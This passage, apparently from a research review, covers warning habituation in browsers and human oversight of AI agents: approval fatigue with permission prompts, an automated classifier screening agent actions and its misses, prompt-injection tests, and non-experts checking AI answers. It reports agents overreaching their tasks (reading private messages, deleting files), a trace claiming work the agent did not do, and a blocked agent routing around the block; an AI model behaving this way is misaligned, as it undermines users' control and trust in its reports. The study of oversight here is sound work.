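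### Habituation

The new warning may have kept its effect partly because people rarely saw it. Most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, and people become used to warnings they see often.

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a type of brain scan that shows which areas are active, to measure how people respond to repeated warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning and kept falling with further exposures. It fell much less for a *polymorphic* warning, which changes its appearance each time.

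The usual explanation is that the brain forms a model of something on first seeing it and unconsciously compares what it sees later with that model. If they match, the person looks less and relies more on memory. This would mean that people don't choose to stop paying attention, and that telling them to concentrate may do little good. It also explains how someone can miss a change in the wording. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, a 2018 paper by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues from the same research group, cites an online experiment in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession. When the text changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

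Vance and colleagues tested whether a night's rest undoes the effect. They scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 260 images, most of them warnings, for three seconds each. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed, for example by gaining a symbol or a red background, or by shaking or growing as they appeared. People's eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. People kept paying more attention to the changing warnings, although their attention to these did not recover more overnight.

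People do not normally view hundreds of warnings while lying in a scanner, and the study did not measure whether anyone obeyed them. The same paper therefore reports a three-week field trial with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Each weekday they chose, installed and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a screen listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four rules before they started.

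Both groups at first rejected 87% of the apps that broke a rule. After three weeks, students whose warnings changed in appearance still rejected 76%, while those who always saw the same design rejected 55%. They had seen fewer than five warnings a day on average, and more than a third of all the warnings listed a forbidden permission, a far higher share of real dangers than among certificate warnings. In a survey at the end, the students rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, so they still knew what to look for even though they were rejecting fewer of the apps that broke a rule.

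The main alternative explanation is that students learned from experience that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that it was equally true of both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. The trial has other limits. The students were doing an assigned task for course credit, and another 32 dropped out early. Three weeks is also too short to show whether people eventually get used to changing warnings too, although adherence in that group was already falling. The manager, who sees forty citation warnings a month, has less exposure than the students had, but a programmer who answers a coding agent's approval prompts may have much more.

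### Padlocks and company names

For decades, browsers also showed a padlock in the address bar when the certificate check succeeded. The padlock meant that the connection was encrypted and the certificate matched the address. Phishing sites could display it too, because they can get valid certificates for their own addresses.

von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users about the padlock. Only 11% thought that it meant a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59% thought that it meant this and other things as well, and 30% thought that it meant only other things, such as protection from phishing. The headline finding, that 89% of people misunderstand the padlock, depends on strict marking. Someone who ticked both "the connection to the website is secure" and "the website is secure" counted as mistaken, and many people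 may not see a difference. It is more worrying that 51% thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site.

The survey also showed people a page from an unfamiliar online shop and asked whether they would continue with an order. When the address bar showed a padlock, 74% said yes, compared with 50% when it did not. Among those who mentioned the padlock, people who misunderstood it were more likely to find the shop trustworthy (88%) than people who understood it (75%). The purchase was imaginary, and the questions about trust may have made people look for a padlock they would normally overlook. Google, where all three authors worked, had already announced that it would eventually remove the symbol. Other research they cite had similar results, including a study in which more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs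 of HTTPS.

Before issuing an *extended-validation certificate*, the certificate authority checked which legal entity owned the site. Browsers then displayed the company's name beside the address. As an added safeguard, a customer was supposed to notice if the name was missing from a copy of her bank's site.

Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested this by hiding the company name from 1% of ordinary Chrome users for two weeks and comparing them with another 1% who could still see it. Each group contained millions of browsers. Users who couldn't see the name submitted forms at almost exactly the same rate (43.5% in both groups) and were no less willing to let the browser fill in their credit card details. They also didn't leave sites sooner or download less. The only clear difference was that fewer of them opened the panel behind the label, and the researchers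 suspect that many of the missing clicks would have been accidental. However, one of the twenty most popular sites with such certificates received fewer visits from people who couldn't see its name.

The experiment used genuine sites, so it imitates an attack in which a false site looks exactly right except for the missing label. It can't show whether a missing label would lead people to look more closely at an odd address. In a separate survey, Thompson and colleagues showed people a PayPal or HSBC login page with a company label, sometimes with the country code of Mexico, Russia or Brazil. At most 8% of any group noticed something odd about the code, and people felt about equally comfortable logging in whichever code they saw. A correct label could mislead even a careful reader, because the company's legal name may be unfamiliar. The finance site Mint, for example, appeared as "Intuit Inc."

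Safari had already stopped showing the company name by then, and Brave did not show the label. Google announced the end of Chrome's padlock in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). According to Helme (2023), a settings icon replaced it on computers and Android phones, partly because that icon does not imply that a site is trustworthy, and on iPhones the padlock was removed without a replacement. By then the padlock also did little to distinguish one site from another. TechSpot reports that more than 95% of the pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, whereas in 2013 only 14% of the top million sites did. In their talk slides, Thompson and colleagues compared a car's "check engine" light with an imaginary light that reads "engine OK". A driver would soon stop looking at the "engine OK" light and might not notice when it went out.

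### When ignoring advice is rational

Herley argues that users who ignore security advice are often making a sensible decision. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes a year per user, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

He applies the same reasoning to phishing. He estimated American losses at about $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. Banks usually refunded the victims. If each of those adults spent a minute a day reading web addresses carefully, that time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage. He says security experts describe the worst case and treat users' time as free, while users respond to what usually happens. He accepts that the advice has some benefit,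 but argues that it takes too much of users' time to be worth following.

The best reply to Herley is that better design changed what people did. If users had weighed the trouble against the benefit and decided to ignore certificate warnings, a blue button and a hidden link should not have led a quarter of them to turn back. Much of their behaviour looks more like habit, or like taking the easiest option on the screen. This challenges Herley's account of why people ignore warnings, but it doesn't show that obeying them is worth the trouble. When most warnings are false, the time people lose by turning back supports his argument. It is also supported by how people in both browsers obeyed the accurate malware and phishing warnings far more often than the unreliable certificate warnings, although the two kinds of warning looked different.

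His calculation also leaves out any attacks that warnings deterred. He notes that criminals preferred to do without certificates because they did not want to set off a warning, which suggests that warnings did prevent some attacks. Deterrence requires only that enough people obey the warnings, so each user can still reasonably leave that to others.

The argument is strongest when attacks are rare, losses are small and the person doing the work is also the one at risk. A dissident in Syria was in a different position, and so is the manager. Legal AI tools make enough errors to be worth checking, and a wrong decision could cost her company far more than an hour of her time is worth. But she spends the hour and the company bears most of the loss, so skipping the check may be rational for her and still be bad for the company.

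### Changes with evidence behind them

Making the safe choice prominent and the unsafe one harder to find has the strongest evidence, because Felt and colleagues tested it in a randomised experiment and then saw a similar improvement in tens of millions of real cases. It suits situations where the safe choice is known in advance and has few drawbacks.

Browsers can also follow Cranor's advice and take some decisions away from users. In 2013, 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings offered no way to continue. When an otherwise safe page tried to load something from a dangerous site, Firefox blocked that part without asking. Blocking is acceptable only if false alarms are very rare or a mistaken block does little harm.

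The base-rate arithmetic and the research on habituation give good support for showing fewer warnings, though direct trials give less. Google has taken this approach with sites that don't use HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask permission before a user's first visit to any such public site. Private sites, such as those on a home network, carry less risk and are exempt. In Google's trial, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week, according to Chrome Unboxed.

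The evidence for changing a warning's appearance is promising but limited, because it comes from one field trial with students and a few laboratory experiments. There is good evidence that padlocks and company names did not work as intended, but none of these studies measured whether removing them makes people safer.

Other common remedies have helped less. Clearer wording raised adherence by about one percentage point. The evidence on extra clicks is mixed. Felt and colleagues put the gain at 2 to 15%, but about 85% of Firefox users who reached the final confirmation box went ahead anyway. Links to further explanation made almost no difference because hardly anyone used them. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details".

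## Approving and reviewing the actions of AI agents

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out a task by itself in many steps, which can include running commands, editing files, browsing the web and sending messages. A person supervising an agent has to judge steps that she did not choose, whereas a browser warning interrupts something the user has decided to do. If the manager's company let its AI system act on its own legal analysis, the system might cancel the standing orders and send the supplier a notice of termination, and the manager would have to supervise each of these steps.

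People usually check an agent's work at two points. Before a step, the agent shows a *permission prompt* and waits for the person to approve or refuse. After the task, the person can read a *trace*, a record of the steps the agent took, and decide whether to accept the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners also set limits in advance and watch agents work. How closely they supervised depended on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had.

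### How often people stop a dangerous command

Claude Code is an agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. It described the result as *approval fatigue*, in which people who have seen many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly half of command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

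A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

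People stopped the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's *classifier*, a second AI model that decides whether each of the agent's actions may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People did worse as prompts accumulated. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

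The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to programmers in general, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and does not show individuals becoming less attentive. The classifier's 89% is hard to interpret because Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for this experiment. Anthropic was also assessing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since it says business customers who use the classifier complete about 25% more code changes. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these problems probably don't account for all of it.

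Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that relied on the classifier. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so serious harm may have been more likely in those sessions whether the user or the classifier checked the actions.

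### Two dangerous commands in a thousand

Suppose two in every 1,000 permission prompts are dangerous, so a programmer who answers 10,000 prompts sees 20 dangerous commands. She would stop about three of them at the testers' average catch rate, and one at the rate for people who have already answered 50 prompts. The classifier would stop about 18.

A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of these prompts. At the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports, users would refuse 300 of the 10,000, fifteen times the number of dangerous commands. Most refusals would therefore have some other reason, such as a change the user did not want. The example also shows that people stop reading because they so rarely find a dangerous command. At ten seconds a prompt, the programmer would spend about 83 minutes reading for each one.

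In March, Anthropic found that the classifier also raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. At that rate, the classifier would block about 40 harmless commands along with the 18 dangerous ones, so a little under a third of its blocks would be justified. A false alarm does little harm here, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task without consulting anyone.

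People seem to do much better than Anthropic's testers in a browser game in which they approve or refuse an agent's commands. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. Players caught about 67% of threats, roughly five times the testers' rate.

The two rates cannot be compared directly. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, so players had good reason to suspect every prompt. Players also knew to look for threats and were penalised for mistakes, while the testers were busy coding and did not know a command had been planted. The players were volunteers, they judged different commands, and each game lasted only 60 seconds, according to Scale X's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*. Some players also achieved a high catch rate by blocking too many commands. About 35% caught every threat,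 but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

The game suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command when they are looking for one. If so, inattention probably explains much of the testers' poor result.

### Knowing what an action will do

Players' success also depended heavily on the kind of threat, so attention was not the only problem. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as one that opens a file of passwords. The command players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and its full text was on the screen just above the prompt.

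Players also refused safe commands. For example, 45% blocked a routine command that clears out old files before a program is rebuilt. A harmless command can look alarming because it contains the word "delete" or its equivalent, and a dangerous one can have a familiar name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, found the same problem outside the game. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

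Plain language should help with this, and Yan (2026) tested plainly worded prompts with people from outside the software industry. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, which Yan calls *overreach*. For instance, the assistant tried to read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget, to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to permanently delete an old timesheet.

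People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. That looks far better than Anthropic's result, but overreach made up more than a third of the actions, a share similar to that of threats in the game. Overreach is also sometimes welcome. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad it did. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant read their private messages, which no task required.

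For a second group, an AI model had already allowed eight of the actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that were overreach, to the user. These participants saw fewer prompts and spent longer on each, about 12 seconds compared with 8 in the first group, but they still approved 46% of the overreach. Because the model had referred every case of overreach, these errors came from the participants' own decisions. The simulation had no real consequences, and people might guard their actual bank records more carefully.

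### Reading the trace afterwards

Reviewing finished work avoids the interruptions, but the person has to find an error in a long record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review, run mostly by researchers at Microsoft. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its steps in text and screenshots. Each had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

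In the first study, people gave the agent several tasks and checked the results with the existing trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three people noticed. On another task, the participant believed a trace that said the agent had added three items to an online food order, but the order contained only two. A trace is partly the agent's own account of its work, so an error in the work can appear in the trace as a success.

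The researchers then tried three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each summary was used with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. The explanations people gave are more informative than these percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to the agent's plan, but an agent can make mistakes while carrying out a sensible plan.

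For the last study, the team added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. Participants judged eight finished tasks, four with the new interface and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
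| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With 48 judgments for each interface, the gain in accuracy amounts to two more right answers. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, and that accuracy rose only because people raised two fewer false alarms with the new one. In such a small study, the time saved could easily be due to chance. The rise in confidence could be too, though that is less likely.

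If the rise is real, it matters more than the time saved, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer has less reason to check it again. The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's trace recorded as met, even when the trace was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence, much as browser padlocks could. Participants could also redo the work themselves in a browser, but several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life, so 54% may be optimistic.

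### Whether supervising agents wears down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people will get worse at these checks the more they use agents. They start from the *irony of automation*, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what the machine is doing. This leaves her badly prepared for the rare and difficult cases that she must still handle.

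Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse. The user has her own task to finish while she supervises, and the agent produces text faster than she can read it, so she relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code must be right if it passes its tests. As she gets less practice at judging the work, she relies on these shortcuts more, a pattern the paper describes as "oversight degrades the overseer".

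The evidence for declining attention is better than the evidence for declining skill. Anthropic's testers caught less as their sessions went on, as one would expect from research on habituation. For the loss of skill over months or years, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on evidence from other kinds of automation, programmers' own accounts, and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. This evidence doesn't measure long-term decline among people who supervise agents, though it makes such decline plausible.

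The argument also applies differently to non-experts. The manager has no legal skill to lose, but a junior lawyer who spends her first years approving an agent's drafts may never learn to judge them, and the company might later have nobody to ask.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users judge a search engine's results after it returns them, but must authorise an agent's actions while it works, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The Claude Code figures give this reply some support, since some users have adapted by switching off the approval prompts.

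The paper proposes many remedies, including regular breaks, practice without AI, and having the work approved by someone who does not benefit from it. The manager wants to be rid of the contract, so she has a reason to approve. The paper also suggests training people to notice when their attention slips. That may be difficult. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which began with interviews and observations of 12 people, found that users could describe such lapses but might not recognise them as they happened.

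Planting known errors is more promising, since it doesn't depend on the person's sense of how she is doing. If a company added 18 harmless fakes to every 1,000 prompts in the earlier example, 20 prompts would call for a refusal instead of two, and the company could measure each person's catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance. Planting errors also works only if the fakes resemble real dangers. The paper does not test any of its proposals.

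### Asking fewer and better questions

Showing fewer prompts, the simplest response to approval fatigue, seems to help only a little on its own. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, before they had much chance to tire. Yan's second group had ten prompts instead of 18 and did no better.

Letting people write rules in advance did not help either. Yan asked a third group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9. But people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall they blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% in the group that approved every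 action. They felt no less in control than the others. Yan's data don't show why they approved so much. The comparison also isn't fully randomised, because recruitment for this group continued after the others were full.

Claude Code can show the user a plan before it changes anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve individual actions. Plans suit non-experts because they are usually easier to understand than commands and arrive while the user is still thinking about what she wants. The manager may be unable to judge a clause in a letter, but she can object to sending the letter before she has spoken to the supplier.

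However, the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and nobody has counted how many dangerous plans they accept. Approving a plan also doesn't check whether the agent follows it. The people who accepted wrong answers from Magentic-UI because the steps looked sensible mistakenly treated a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it.

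Making actions reversible reduces the damage when a check fails. Claude Code's classifier does not examine edits to files inside a project, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. For actions that can be undone, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel, then a chance to reverse the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts make clear what can be undone. But somebody still has to notice the error, and people reviewing Magentic-UI's work missed nearly half of the wrong answers. Some actions, such as posting a secret in public, can't be undone.

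Automated screening has the best results so far. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence the decision. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the contents of the script, which most players of the game failed to do with `npm run analyze`. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders those cases. The second stage cuts false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but also lets more dangerous actions through.

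In March, the full system missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real work at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

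These mistakes suggest dividing the work between software and the user. Software seems to be better than people at working out what a command will do, but only the user knows what she meant to authorise. The remaining prompts could therefore ask about her intentions, in words she understands. Such prompts may still let a good deal of overreach through, since people in Yan's study often approved it even when the prompt described it plainly.

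### Checking the screening program

The classifier is now usually the first safeguard in Claude Code. Anthropic began making it the default for individual and small-team accounts in August 2026, and interactive sessions in current versions start with it on. Most users can't assess how well it works, so they depend on whoever tests it.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic or from firms working with it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld others. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The result is more convincing because Anthropic could not have adjusted the classifier to fit the withheld attacks.

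Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. It tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier and its related safeguards switched on. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with those safeguards off, so the test supports the claim that the models resist these attacks but reveals little about how much the screening adds. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) responded that he would like more independent confirmation.

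*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent stress test of the classifier. Yan reports that the classifier let some excessive actions through when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. This is consistent with Anthropic's own finding that the classifier has trouble judging what the user has permitted.

The classifier and the agent are both Claude models, so they may also fail to recognize the same dangers. Independently written software would reduce this risk, as with the auditors of Signal's key log. A company that relies on Claude Code could therefore add a screening program from another developer. The company could also plant dangerous commands and count how many get through. Someone with no technical knowledge could understand that count, but an expert would have to write commands that resemble real attacks.

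After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge an agent that has repeatedly attempted actions flagged as dangerous, and she may have had little practice at judging its actions during the session. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems.

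## Checking an AI's answer without knowing the subject

Someone who checks an answer usually has more time than someone who approves an agent's commands. The manager can take a week to look things up before she acts on the legal analysis. But she knows little contract law, so more time may not help her tell a good analysis from a bad one.

A non-expert could also accept the AI's answers unchecked, so a check is worth her time only if it makes her right more often. If an AI answers 75% of questions correctly, a person who accepts every answer will be right 75% of the time. A check that takes her twenty minutes a question and leaves her right 74% of the time is worse than no check.

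Deferring to an AI can be a reasonable policy. Researchers often judge whether a person relied on an AI appropriately by the outcome, so accepting a wrong answer always counts as a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) favors judging the strategy instead, by asking whether the person could expect the AI to do better than she would. If she is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, she should accept its answer when she is unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld add that a person who goes only by the AI's past record can't outperform the AI.

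### Using one's own knowledge and deferring on the rest

An overseer can improve on pure deference without assessing the AI's work at all. She answers the questions she knows and accepts the AI's answer to the others. Suppose she knows a share *k* of the answers and the AI is right with probability *a*. If the AI's errors fall evenly across the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't, she will be right with probability

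*k* + (1 − *k*)*a*.

Suppose a non-expert knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the AI's answers to the rest. If the AI is 75% accurate on both sets of questions, she will be right 82.5% of the time, which is 7.5 percentage points better than the AI alone. If the AI is 98% accurate on both, she will be right 98.6% of the time, a gain of only 0.6 points. In both cases she catches 30% of the AI's errors, all on questions she could have answered herself.

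Even these figures rest on assumptions that favor her. A very good AI probably makes most of its errors on hard questions, whose answers she is less likely to know. She may also be wrong about some of what she thinks she knows. If she is right on only 95% of the questions she feels sure about, she still raises the weaker AI's accuracy to 81%, but she lowers the stronger AI's to 97.1%.

This arithmetic matters for interpreting the experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). The experiment used *sandwiching*, a design in which the AI is better at a task than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts do the task with the AI's help, and researchers compare their answers with an expert standard. One test used multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other used questions about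 a story of roughly 5,000 words, which participants did not have time to read in the five minutes allowed.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People talking to the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

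People working with the AI clearly did better than either people or the AI alone. Participants said they asked the AI for definitions and single facts before asking for an answer, and put each option to it in a fresh conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. The experiment therefore looked like evidence that non-experts can get reliable answers out of an unreliable AI by cross-examining it.

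The study was small, with results from only four people on each test after Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth who had scored above 80% without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which methods worked, an advantage a real overseer doesn't have. When the group's combined confidence in an exam answer was at its maximum of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

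In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts. On the exam questions, participants sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. The gap was wider in a replication with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered what they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. The message counts alone don't prove this, since people probably talked longest about the hardest questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway.

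The size of the gain also supports the suggestion. Each exam question had four options, so people who scored 57.2% on their own would have known about 43% of the answers if they guessed the rest. If they had deferred to the AI on everything they didn't know, they would have scored between 76% and 80%, depending on which of the AI's two scores applied. They actually scored 75.4%. This rough calculation shows that they could have done as well as they did without spotting any of the AI's mistakes.

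On the reading test, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues think deference explains less of the result there, because nobody had time to read the story. Participants used a better method on this test, asking the AI for a quotation that contained the answer and then looking for the quotation in the text.

### Twenty minutes of research on each answer

Recchia and colleagues followed the reanalysis with two experiments on questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

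In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each by talking to GPT-3.5, without using the web. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was right for three and wrong for one. Half the participants also saw arguments the model had written for both sides. On their own, people were right 55% of the time. With the AI's help they reached 69%, or 73% if they had seen both arguments. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's initial answer.

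According to the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants corrected 72 of the 192 wrong answers. In 20 of these cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, but in 40 others participants drew out a contradiction or worked out the answer from several replies. The published percentages imply that they also failed to accept about 100 of the 576 right answers, which outweighed the corrections. People who saw both arguments did better when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

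Participants had much better conditions in the main experiment. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and paid each of them at least $840 to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the participant moved a slider to show how likely she thought each possible answer was, read GPT-4's answer, and moved the slider again. She then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but participants knew only that it was usually, though not always, correct.

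Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For example, one task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by one word, and the guidance was to look up the exact meaning of each. A dictionary is enough for that, but not for deciding whether a court would admit a piece of hearsay evidence.

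After about 16 hours of research each, participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have been right 75% of the time. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with the guidance did slightly worse, a statistically significant difference. That difference disappeared in a second round, in which the researchers changed the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer.

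The guidance was often poor, which is one likely reason it didn't help. GPT-4 chose the research questions itself, even for the 12 answers it got wrong. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions for those answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, rising to 55% for those GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

Seeing the AI's answer may not have helped much either. A separate group of ten people who never saw it scored 73% using web searches alone. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to support firm conclusions, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, the high scores show that some people without special knowledge can research such questions very well.

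### Confidence that rises with research

Most worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less when it was wrong, so the research was of some use. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants often took a lack of contrary evidence as support. One wrote of a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

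That participant's reasoning has some merit, because someone who looks for a flaw and finds none should become somewhat more confident. Suppose her research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, misleadingly, for 10% of right ones. If she starts out 75% confident, her confidence should rise to about 79% when she finds no contradiction and fall to 50% when she finds one. Averaged over all the wrong answers, it should drop to about 71%. Uninformative research would leave it at 75%. An average rise on wrong answers therefore suggests that participants gave too much weight to the support they found. A wrong answer by GPT-4 could contain many true statements, and confirming those is weak evidence for the conclusion. The manager could likewise grow too confident in the analysis as she finds one cited decision after another in the database.

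GPT-3.5 and these versions of GPT-4 are old, and current models are far better at law and medicine. A current model might write more useful guidance, but it would also be harder for a checker to do better than simply accepting every answer. Someone who checks 100 answers from an AI that is 98% accurate has two errors to find and 98 right answers that she might wrongly reject. The experiments also tested only simple methods, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the results provide little evidence about stronger ones, such as debates over several rounds.

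### Evidence without a verdict

The people in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study at Google DeepMind had an easier task, because they judged one sentence at a time and a web page might state the relevant fact directly. The AI rater, which was more accurate than they were overall, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a measure of the AI's confidence.

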